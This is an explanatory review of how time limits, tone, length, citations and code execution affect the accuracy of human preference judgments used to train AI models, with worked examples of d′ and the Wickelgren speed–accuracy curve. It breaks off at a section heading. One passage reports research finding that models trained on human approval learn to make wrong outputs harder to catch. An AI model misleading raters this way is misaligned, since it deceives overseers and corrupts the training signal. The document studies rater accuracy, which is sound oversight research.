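# How evaluation conditions change the accuracy of human preference judgments

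## What is an accurate preference judgment, and why do raters miss errors?

A preference judgment is a person's verdict on which of two AI outputs is better, or on how good a single output is. Raters, the people who give these verdicts, may be crowdworkers paid by the task, specialists in some field, or volunteers on a public website. Companies that build large language models collect the verdicts in bulk to rank models and train new ones. Both uses depend on raters usually being able to tell a good output from a bad one. Raters often can, but they also miss factual mistakes, bugs and faulty arguments, and how many they miss depends partly on the conditions they work under.

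### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The best-known way of training on preference judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference judgments on model outputs and use them to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, higher for responses that raters would probably prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The raters' judgments therefore affect the language model only through the reward model.

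A rater typically sees two responses to the same prompt side by side and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. As Lambert notes, developers commonly reduce this mark to a binary signal, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected", so a hesitant vote can count as much as an emphatic one.

The standard reward model turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one, the predicted chance that a rater picks the chosen one is

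$$P = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

and training minimises $-\log P$, averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose raters see many similar pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, and pick the right one with probability $p$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score gap equals $p$, so the gap is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The right answer ends up about 2.2 points ahead when $p = 0.90$ and about 1.05 points ahead when $p = 0.74$. Random mistakes therefore shrink the gap, but the right answer still scores higher. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can reverse the gap. If raters pick the right answer only 40% of the time when the wrong one sounds more confident, the gap on those pairs is −0.41, and the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. Hiring more raters of the same kind would only make the estimate of −0.41 more precise.

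(Reward models also add distortions of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often reward models and people favoured responses that the researchers had altered in one surface respect, such as vagueness or jargon, and found that the two rates differed systematically. Accurate raters are not enough for an accurate reward model, then, but it's hard to see how to get one without them.)

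Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI-written preference labels used to train the latest models is unknown. Developers also run a separate training stage on tasks where a program can check the answer, and in that stage the check replaces the reward model. Human judgments presumably matter most on the remaining tasks, which have no easy automatic check.

### Taste, correctness and gold labels

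"Which response is better?" can be a question about taste or about correctness, and accuracy only makes sense for the second. If two raters disagree about which of two birthday poems is more charming, neither has made an error. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses some 12,000 votes from a public website where users compare two anonymous AI systems that search the web. It treats the winning response as the one that suited the user, who alone knew what the prompt was for, rather than as the correct one. When three experts judged 100 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. The remaining disagreement must include both error and taste, but the 68% figure doesn't show how much of each. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends the point to specialists, arguing that their disagreement on subjective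 questions is part of what a researcher should want to understand and that a majority vote can erase it.

Most real outputs mix the two. For example, a reply about a rash can be kindly worded but medically wrong. Even a careful rater may choose a wrong answer, because both responses may be wrong and the rater can only pick the less bad one.

Researchers can score raters' judgments of correctness against a gold label, a reference verdict they have reason to trust more than the rater's. Programming problems come with unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Exam-style questions come with an answer key. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both. Its programming problems had an average of 34 unit tests each. Its reading questions were on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of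 words), and their answer key came from three to five people who read without a time limit. The raters scored against these labels had a time limit.

Both sides of that last comparison are human judgments. The untimed readers' judgments were treated as the gold label because those readers had more time and there were several of them. A gold label is often just a human judgment made under better conditions, which is some reason to expect that better conditions would help ordinary raters too.

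Such labels are expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators read each answer, inspected the evidence and recorded the web address and passage behind every verdict. This cost about $7.50 per claim, and a long answer may contain dozens of claims. Two further annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of them. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the second pair worked from the passages that the first annotators had picked, so they would tend to share any mistake that came from a badly chosen passage.

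An easier method is to plant the errors. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes pairs of long factual answers in which researchers put one to three wrong numbers, names or dates into one answer. Three human annotators then compared the answers in each pair. They called a tie in 18% of cases and picked the answer without the planted errors in 76.83% of the rest, so they identified the better answer in roughly 63% of all comparisons.

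Gold labels can also be wrong. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as factually consistent with their sources. A language model proposed possible errors, people removed the false alarms, and 128 of the 500 summaries were found to contain real inconsistencies. A rater scored against the original labels would have been marked wrong for catching these errors.

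Rater accuracy is easiest to measure on tasks with unit tests or answer keys, which are the tasks where developers need raters least. Experiments on raters use these tasks anyway because scoring a judgment requires a gold label. Researchers hope that conditions that help people judge a checkable program will also help them judge a report that can't be checked. That seems plausible for some conditions and doubtful for others.

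### Accuracy, false positives and sensitivity

Accuracy is the share of a rater's verdicts that match the gold label. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts as correct. Agreement is how often raters give the same verdict. It is popular because it needs no gold label, but it is easy to mistake for accuracy, since two raters who fall for the same persuasive mistakes agree perfectly.

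In a hypothetical example, a rater checks 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. The rater accepts 54 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones.

| | Correct answers (60) | Wrong answers (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts | 54 | 20 |
| Rater rejects | 6 | 20 |

The rater is right about 54 + 20 = 74 answers, for an accuracy of 74%. But the false positive rate is 20/40, or 50%, so the rater is as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject it. Accuracy is higher than 50% in large part because most answers were correct and the rater accepts most answers. Accepting every answer would have given an accuracy of 60%.

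Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a rater separates right from wrong outputs, apart from any leaning towards yes or no. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for problems like spotting a faint blip on a noisy screen. The theory supposes that each answer leaves the rater with an impression of how sound it is. Impressions of correct answers and of wrong answers form two bell curves that overlap, and the rater accepts whatever lies above some cut-off. d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

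$$d' = z(\text{share of correct outputs accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong outputs accepted})$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. For the invented rater, d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.50) = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. A d′ of zero would mean right and wrong answers look the same to the rater.

A companion number, the criterion $c$, locates the cut-off. It is minus the average of the same two z-values, in this case −0.64, and a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models acting as overseers, spells out why the two numbers need separating: a judge's accuracy can change because the judge sees the difference better or because the judge has become more suspicious, and these call for opposite remedies. (In that paper the "signal" is a flaw, so the sign of $c$ runs the other way.)

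Two more invented raters, given the same 100 answers, make this concrete.

| Rater | Correct accepted (of 60) | Wrong accepted (of 40) | Accuracy | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 54 | 20 | 74% | 50% | 1.28 |
| Wary | 44 | 10 | 74% | 25% | 1.30 |
| Discerning | 54 | 10 | 84% | 25% | 1.96 |

The trusting and the wary rater have the same accuracy and almost the same sensitivity. The wary rater accepts half as many wrong answers but rejects ten more correct ones. Telling raters to be stricter could make a trusting rater wary without improving their judgment. Only the discerning rater is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. So when an experiment reports that a new condition reduced false positives, the change in how often raters accepted correct outputs matters a lot too.

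A rater's accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, the trusting rater, judging as before, accepts 81 of the correct answers and catches 5 of the 10 errors, which makes 86 right verdicts. Accuracy rises by 12 points because the model improved, but the rater still misses half of the errors.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment with 210 people. Each participant read the record of a puzzle game up to the point where one player, the Worker, responded to an instruction to place a piece, and then judged the move. When the Worker's message was generic, people accepted 79.0% of correct moves and 78.3% of wrong ones. When the message hedged, they accepted 73.7% of correct moves and 36.4% of wrong ones. These averages give a d′ of about 0.02 for generic messages and 0.98 for hedged ones. Readers of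 hedged messages became slightly more suspicious of all moves, but most of the change came from telling correct moves from wrong ones, which the generic message had given them no basis for doing.

In a pairwise comparison, accuracy means choosing the correct output from a pair with one correct and one incorrect output, so guessing scores 50%. Comparing these scores with those from tasks where raters accept or reject an output requires care.

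### What raters go by when checking is costly

Reading an answer takes about a minute, but checking it properly may mean looking up a dozen facts or working through a program line by line. Raters who are paid per judgment therefore have good reason to rely on quicker cues, such as tone, fluency, length, neat formatting and citations. These cues are reasonable to use, since in ordinary life people who sound sure and write clearly often do know more. They become unreliable when they are only loosely tied to correctness, or when a model can produce them easily.

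The main study of this for language models, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), asked crowdworkers to judge responses to requests to summarise a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something. The responses came from four models of the time, plus reference texts. One group scored each response for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. A separate group marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar, overstepping what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring formatting instructions, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. Using separate groups prevented the search for errors from influencing the quality scores.

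The researchers then fitted a regression to see how far each type of error, when present, pulled down the overall score. Six of the ten types had some weight. Refusals had the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request counted too, but for much less. An overall score can therefore look healthy while hiding exactly the failures that are hardest to see. (The four types with no weight were also very rare, in under 1% of outputs, so their absence says little.)

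That result assumes the error marks are accurate, but an earlier attention check gave a reason to doubt them. Hosking and colleagues had included some responses that belonged to a different prompt. Raters spotted these more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, even though a true statement stays true under the wrong question and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. It looks as if raters' general impression of a response influenced their judgments of specific errors. Agreement between raters was also lowest on factual errors, at 0.64 after correcting for chance, compared with 0.94 for refusals.

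In a second experiment, the researchers varied tone directly by giving the models a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to be cautious and uncertain. Two other instructions made the language simpler or more complex, but had less effect on judgments of fact. Crowdworkers marked errors as before. Since tone might affect the true number of errors, the researchers also annotated 300 examples themselves for each error type to estimate the true rates. With refusals excluded, the rates of factual error were as follows.

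| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' rate | Authors' rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers undercounted factual errors in every condition. The shortfall grew from 16 points to 22 when the model sounded confident and shrank to about 5 when it sounded unsure. Raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive responses, even though those contained the most errors by the paper's count.

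The gap between crowdworkers and authors is large enough that it's hard to explain away, but the differences between the rows of the authors' column are less reliable. Splitting 300 examples over five versions of the instruction leaves about 60 each, so 20.3% and 24.6% are about 12 errors and 14 or 15. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. And the authors knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The safest reading is that assertive wording led crowdworkers to report fewer errors without reducing the number that were there.

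Raters who are allowed to check facts but have no time or incentive to do so mostly won't. Hosking and colleagues told their error checkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them £0.60 for each pair of responses. The median rater earned over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to read two responses and go through a checklist of errors in each. The fact-checkers, by comparison, were paid $7.50 for a single claim.

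### Does this hold for newer models and other raters?

Later studies have tested parts of this picture, and they complicate it in useful ways.

Tone is a weak guide to whether an answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), so it is reasonable for a rater to distrust hesitation. But hedging separated right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a rater who judged by tone alone would do barely better than chance.

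Length can also mislead raters. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate, from a model's explanation alone, how likely its answer was to be correct. Most lacked the expertise to answer the harder questions themselves. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. Their confidence also shifted with how certain the wording sounded. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal probability of being right, people got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. So people do use tone when it is informative, but matching it to the model's confidence requires changing the output, which a rater can't do.

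Raters also tend to favor longer responses in training data. According to *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), always picking the longer response would match the human preference about 61%, 59% and 67% of the time in three widely used preference datasets. Some of this preference is surely deserved, since a longer answer may be more complete.

The main evidence against a strong effect of tone comes from medicine, but it is weak. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about common complaints such as heartburn or a child's fever. Accuracy affected trust most, and confident or tentative phrasing made little difference. However, participants thought the chatbot sounded confident regardless of the phrasing, so they may hardly have noticed the difference. Accuracy, tone and disclaimers also didn't vary independently across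 the 15 replies, and the authors, not clinicians, decided which advice was accurate. People may also be better at judging advice on heartburn than a news summary they can't verify.

Even here, between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that a given piece of wrong advice was accurate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw only a model's answer agreed with it 78.2% of the time when it was wrong. They also spent less time on wrong answers than on right ones (0.89 minutes against 1.05). The researchers warn that the 78.2% figure reflects their deliberate choice of questions that most people get wrong. Because a false positive rate depends on the questions used, comparing rates between conditions in one study can be much more informative than comparing them between studies.

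Groups of raters differ most in how they respond to citations. Among the volunteers in Miroyan and colleagues' web-search data, answers were more likely to win if they had citations that supported the claim (a coefficient of 0.285), but irrelevant citations had nearly the same association (0.273). These volunteers seem to have responded mainly to the presence of a citation. Scientists seem harder to mislead. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform where researchers compare AI answers about the scientific literature, found that its users favoured citations that supported the text, and that length had less than half the weight it had among the web-search volunteers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for content and for which models were competing. Researchers preferred answers that drew on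 more varied sources but had fewer citations overall, and length no longer had a significant effect. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training, answers lost more often when their in-text citations didn't match their reference lists.

The scientists had access to the cited papers but may not have used it, so access may not explain the difference between their judgments and the volunteers'. In interviews for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only 1 of 10 domain experts checked an AI system's citations without being asked; the others came across wrong ones by accident. The volunteers and scientists also differed in expertise, question type and setting, and the effects of these differences can't be separated using these datasets. That would require an experiment that changes one factor and holds the others constant.

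### Which conditions can change

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats checking AI systems as signal detection. It lists causes of missed warning signs both in the person (such as poor training or lack of motivation) and in the set-up (such as a badly designed interface or too little time). Hosking's data include a small demonstration that the set-up matters. The error checkers also gave overall scores, and these tracked the errors more closely than the scores of the group that had never seen the checklist.

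The organiser can change five conditions without replacing the human judge or having an AI argue for an answer: the time per comparison, whether raters can run code or search the web, whether they compare answers or rate each one alone, whether the judgment is split into smaller questions, and whether raters must give reasons for their verdict. AI-written critiques and debates between models, which are part of scalable oversight, offer a different kind of help, but they also add persuasive arguments that the rater must judge. Changing the five conditions does not alter the model, which matters because Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong outputs harder to catch.

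## How much does accuracy depend on the time allowed for each judgment?

Time is the easiest of the five conditions to change, because the organiser only has to reset a timer. A rater with no time to check an answer can do little better than guess from its tone, so some extra time must help. The benefit eventually shrinks, at a rate that depends on the task and the rater. Psychologists have a simple formula that helps in thinking about both.

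### The speed–accuracy curve

In many kinds of task, people who answer faster are worse at telling right from wrong. Among the likely reasons, according to Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, are that people in a hurry look for less information and process it less systematically. In 1977 the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren described the pattern with a curve that gives sensitivity, d′, after a time $t$:

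$$d'(t) = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > \delta$$

Before time $\delta$, d′ is zero. For someone rating AI outputs, $\delta$ is mostly the time it takes to read the prompt and the response, since until then the rater has almost no basis for a judgment. The rate $\beta$ reflects how fast the rater checks the response after that. It is higher for a short answer, or for a rater who knows where mistakes tend to be. The ceiling $\lambda$ is the sensitivity the rater would approach with unlimited time, and it depends on what the rater knows and can find out.

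Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda = 2$, $\beta = 0.5$ per minute and $\delta = 1$ minute. The last column below converts d′ into accuracy for a rater with no bias towards yes or no, when half of the outputs are correct.

| Time allowed | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 0.79 | 65% |
| 5 minutes | 1.73 | 81% |
| 10 minutes | 1.98 | 84% |
| No limit | 2.00 | 84% |

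Increasing the time per judgment from two minutes to five raises accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and another five minutes adds only about 3. With these values, the gap between accuracy and its ceiling halves every 1.4 minutes.

Now take a second rater who reads and checks just as fast but knows less about the subject, so that $\lambda = 1$. After ten minutes this rater reaches a d′ of 0.99, which the first rater passes in under two and a half minutes, and more time can't close that gap. A rater who has never heard of a dangerous drug interaction won't notice that an answer fails to mention it, however long they look. If they looked the drugs up, the search would raise the ceiling, and they would need the extra time to search and read the results.

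Psychologists developed the formula for laboratory tasks that take seconds, in which one kind of evidence builds up steadily, so applying it to judgments that take minutes is an analogy. Its curve also never falls as time increases, so it leaves out boredom and fatigue.

### Judging news in a few seconds

Some of the clearest experiments on time limits come from research on false news. Sultan and colleagues showed each of 760 Americans 32 headlines, half of them true, laid out as they would appear on Facebook. One group had six seconds to judge whether each headline was accurate, and the other had unlimited time. The limit reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. Estimated sensitivity, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Both groups leaned towards answering "false", and the time limit hardly changed this.

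The three-point difference in accuracy is small, but the six-second limit was also mild, since people in a pilot study without a limit took a median of 6.9 seconds per headline. Headlines also contain little to check, so people probably approach their maximum accuracy quickly.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge the same headlines twice in *Fake news, fast and slow*. The first time, participants had seven seconds and also had to remember a pattern of dots. The second time, they had neither constraint, and they accepted fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. Because the memory task was removed along with the time limit, we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to time alone.

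A rushed first judgment can also make a later, unhurried one less accurate. In a pre-test with politically neutral headlines, people who gave a quick answer and then reconsidered were worse at telling true from false than people who answered only once, with no time limit. In the main experiment, the same was true for political headlines that went against the participant's own party, but not for those that favoured it. A rating form that asks for a quick overall impression before the careful verdict might have the same problem.

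*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) describes the experiment closest to rating AI outputs. For two weeks, 110 people received fresh headlines on their phones three times a day. Each headline was either the original, an accurate paraphrase by GPT-4, or a version into which GPT-4 had inserted false information. Participants had either seven seconds or unlimited time to read the headline, chosen at random. They then rated it from 1 to 5 with no time limit in either condition.

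With the time limit, people rated the false headlines 0.22 points more accurate, and their ratings of true headlines did not change significantly. The gap between true and false headlines shrank from 1.09 points to 0.82, about a quarter. Since participants had unlimited time to think afterwards, they seem to have become worse at telling true from false because they read too fast.

Time pressure made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones in all three experiments. In Bago's and Shevchenko's experiments, this was mainly because participants believed false headlines more, whereas Sultan's participants did worse on both true and false headlines. This difference matters for raters because more false positives would mean more rewards for wrong answers.

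A time limit also has to be fairly tight to affect accuracy on a quick task. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* found that people matched faces less accurately with a target of one second than with two or four. Eight of the 20 participants couldn't keep to the one-second target throughout.

### When the rater has to read something long

Time limits have much larger effects when a correct judgment depends on a long document. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, collected multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of around 4,000 words. (Wen and colleagues later took their reading questions from this set.) To find out which questions people could answer by skimming, Pang and colleagues let some annotators read the question and its four options without a time limit, then gave them 45 seconds to search the text and answer. These annotators got 48.2% right, where guessing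 would give 25%. Annotators who read the whole text without a time limit matched the gold label 91.2% of the time.

This 43-point gap overstates the effect of time for two reasons. The untimed annotators' answers helped determine the gold label. The question writers also earned a bonus for each question that most timed annotators got wrong but untimed annotators got right, so they were trying to make the gap large. As a fairer check on the untimed figure, Pang and colleagues had three new annotators, whose answers didn't affect the gold label, answer 367 of the questions. Their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time. A majority of three is usually more accurate than a single person, so this comparison isn't quite right either, but a better one is unlikely to remove most of the gap.

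The timed annotators' accuracy rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, although the limit stayed at 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think the annotators found better ways of searching, which would correspond to a higher $\beta$. If so, experience at a particular kind of checking can partly make up for a short time limit.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) used texts from the same collection and reported a result that at first seems to conflict with this. Judges chose between two answers, and in most conditions they also saw quotations or human-written arguments for each side. In a pilot with time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, accuracy was virtually the same at all three limits and, if anything, slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90.

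The likely explanation is that all three limits allowed the same strategy. Reading 4,000 words takes about a quarter of an hour. One minute is enough to try a few keyword searches, and two minutes is still nowhere near enough to read the text. Accuracy on such a task probably rises in two steps, once when the rater has had time to search and again when they have had time to read everything, with a fairly flat stretch between them. Wickelgren's single smooth curve misses this. So doubling a timer may achieve nothing if the rater still doesn't have time for the next useful thing they could do. (The pilot was small and the limits changed between rounds, so it could have missed a modest effect.)

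The untimed annotators in Pang's study spent about 50 to 60 minutes on each text and answered 20 questions about it, which comes to less than three minutes per question. An organiser who needs several judgments about one long document can save a lot of reading time by having the same rater make them all.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested time limits closer to those in professional rating work. Its 393 participants each played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They had seven documents of mixed quality, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. In a pilot, people without a time limit took 20 minutes on average.

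Afterwards, participants judged how relevant and trustworthy each document was and which side it supported. Those who had worked without AI help got 36.9% of these judgments right with 10 minutes and 45.3% with 30. However, Zhi and colleagues counted judgments as wrong if the participant hadn't read the document, so some of this gain may come from people opening more documents rather than judging each one better.

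Some participants also had a chatbot that could answer questions about the documents, for all or part of the time. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on their trustworthiness, and lost points for mistakes. The average scores were as follows.

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
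| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |

People who started on their own gained three or four points from the longer limit. People who had the chatbot from the start did better under time pressure, but gained only about one point from the longer limit. Nobody in this experiment was rating the AI, so the parallel with preference judgments is loose. But raters also begin by reading what an AI has written, which may make extra time less valuable to them too.

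### Why a time limit can seem to help

One result appears to point in the opposite direction. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers mark how relevant news documents were to a search topic. They reported that limiting the time improved the judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

*Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena's doctoral thesis, gives details that make the benefit of a time limit much less surprising. Without a limit, workers took a median of only 13 seconds. In the experiment that produced the best results, the document stayed on the screen for a fixed time and workers couldn't answer until it disappeared. A 30-second limit therefore made the typical worker look at the document for more than twice as long as they would have chosen to. The researchers measured agreement with the reference labels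 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For American workers, it was 0.50 without a limit and 0.61 with the fixed 30 seconds.

That is at least as much evidence for a minimum time as for a maximum. In another of the experiments, workers had a maximum of 15 or 30 seconds but could answer earlier. Kappa for the American workers was then 0.49 and 0.47, no better than with no limit at all. For workers in India it was 0.50 and 0.48, against 0.47 without a limit. (Comparisons with a second set of reference labels gave mixed results.)

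A true maximum could still help here by preventing distraction. Maddalena suggests that workers who took more than 30 seconds were probably doing something else at the same time, in which case a cap removes time they weren't spending on the document. Judging relevance is also fairly quick, because a reader can often see what a news article is about by skimming it. Three seconds was too short even for this, but by half a minute most workers may have been about as accurate as they could get. Raters who have to check a dozen facts need more time, and there was a hint of this in the data. Kappa was lowest on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light, and Maddalena concludes that time-limited judgments may suit general topics better.

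The exact optimum of 25 to 30 seconds deserves little weight. The researchers kept the total viewing time per document at 150 seconds, using 25 workers at 6 seconds each, 5 at 30 seconds or 3 at 50 seconds, and combined the workers' verdicts by majority vote. For American workers, kappa was 0.54 at 6 seconds, 0.46 at 10, 0.61 at 30 and 0.48 at 50. These figures rise and fall so irregularly that they probably contain a lot of noise. The advantage of five 30-second judgments over twenty-five 6-second ones is somewhat more convincing, because it appeared in both groups of workers (0.61 against 0.54 in the US, and 0.50 against 0.38 in India). When total viewing time is fixed, combining a few judgments made with adequate time seems to give better results than combining many rushed ones.

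Maddalena's results are reasonably consistent with Pang's. In both studies, the group that spent longer with the text made better judgments. Pang's timed annotators spent less time because of the limit, while Maddalena's faster workers chose to move on.

### Slow judgments are often hard ones

Rating platforms can easily record how long each judgment takes, but researchers can't use these records to work out the best time limit, because the time a rater chooses to spend depends partly on how difficult the judgment is.

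*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to train reward models. People often answer faster when they have a strong preference, so a quick judgment suggests that one response is clearly better. But some raters are faster than others, and complex prompts take everyone longer. The method therefore groups comparisons whose times are comparable, such as all the judgments by one rater, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to score the two responses further apart when the rater answered faster. In tests with artificial data, the method matched the standard one with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The response times were also simulated, so it remains to be seen how well the method works with those of real raters.

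Slower judgments can be less accurate on average even when extra time helps, because raters may spend longer on harder pairs. Suppose a rater spends one minute on each easy pair and gets 95% right, and spends four minutes on each hard pair and gets 65% right. In the platform's records, the slower judgments will be less accurate, so a manager might conclude that raters should work faster and set a one-minute limit. Accuracy on the easy pairs would stay the same, but accuracy on the hard pairs might fall to 55%.

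Real records of judging time are little help in predicting how accuracy would change if the same people had more or less time for the same items. Parrish and colleagues found that judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate. Among Maddalena's workers with no time limit, the best judgments took roughly 5 to 25 seconds, and both faster and slower ones were worse.

Researchers have to assign a time limit at random to learn its effect, as Sultan and Shevchenko did. Even then, a maximum only affects raters who would otherwise have exceeded it. Most of Parrish's judges answered before their 90 seconds were up, so a longer limit might not have changed what they did. A minimum doesn't guarantee that raters spend longer on the judgment, since someone paid per task can leave the page open and wait.

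### How long raters get in practice

Companies rarely publish the limits they set, so most of what is known comes from workers. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a September 2025 *Guardian* article based on interviews with people who rate outputs for Google through contractors. One rater at the contractor GlobalLogic, who worked on Google's Gemini models, said the timer for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time the rater had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. This is one person's account, but the ten raters who spoke to the newspaper described generally tightening deadlines.

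Halving the time limit more than halves the time for checking, because reading takes as long as before. Reading two 500-word responses takes about four minutes, so cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 15 reduces the time for checking from 26 minutes to 11. If each response makes a dozen factual claims, the rater's time per claim falls from a little over a minute to less than half a minute, which is hardly enough to run a search and open one result.

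Raters working on Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, sometimes had even less time, as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

At the other extreme, expert comparisons in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took over an hour each on average. The study tested models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, which took professionals an average of seven hours. Experts from the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them.

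Two experts agreed 71% of the time, but this doesn't show whether an hour was enough. The experts were also judging style, format and relevance, on which they could reasonably differ, and there was no gold label to score them against. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't compare shorter and longer gradings either. The hour spent grading does show that careful checking of long professional work can take far more time than the contract raters described.

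Hardly any studies have varied the time limit while people judged AI outputs. Shevchenko's experiment comes closest, but it used single headlines. Studies of how training affects human judgment have typically set one limit per task, such as 45 seconds, three minutes or ten minutes, so they provide little evidence of how a different limit would have affected accuracy. We therefore don't know how much accuracy Google's raters lost when their time limit went from 30 minutes to 15, or how much they would gain from an hour.

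The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could take AI answers with trustworthy gold labels, randomly assign raters to time limits of, say, 3, 10, 30 and 60 minutes, and record how often they accept right and wrong answers. If d′ were still rising between 30 and 60 minutes, longer limits would be worth considering. If it had levelled off, more knowledgeable raters or better tools would probably help more. But if the raters still hadn't had time to read the sources, d′ might be on a flat stretch like the one in Parrish's pilot, and longer limits could still help.

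## Does running the code make judgments of code more accurate?

A rater can run a program, which isn't possible with a poem or a news summary. A rater who only reads the program has to work out what each variable contains after each line, and people lose track, especially when the program is long. Running the program shows what it does, but only on the inputs that someone tried, so a rater who sees it work twice may become overconfident.

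### What a passing test leaves open

Take a task from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems for beginners. The program should return True if a text consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by a single underscore, and False otherwise. This solution looks reasonable:

```python
import re

def lower_underscore(text):
    return bool(re.search(r"^[a-z]+(_[a-z]+)+$", text))
```

The obvious tests are one text the program should accept and one it should reject. It correctly returns True for `"aa_bb"` and False for an empty text. But it also returns True for `"aa_bb_cc"`, which has three groups of letters, because the last plus sign in the pattern lets the underscore and the letters after it repeat any number of times. Someone fluent in this notation might spot the mistake by reading the code, but anyone who tries `"aa_bb_cc"` will see it, provided they know the answer should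 be False.

One wrong output is enough to show that a program is faulty, but a correct output rules out only the bugs that would have affected that input. Suppose a bug shows up on 5% of the inputs a rater might think of. A rater who runs two tests has about a 10% chance of finding it ($1 - 0.95^2$), and would need 14 tests for an even chance, which is more than most raters will write. A rater who knew which inputs were likely to expose bugs would need far fewer, so choosing the right input can matter more than running the program many times.

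### Supplying the right test

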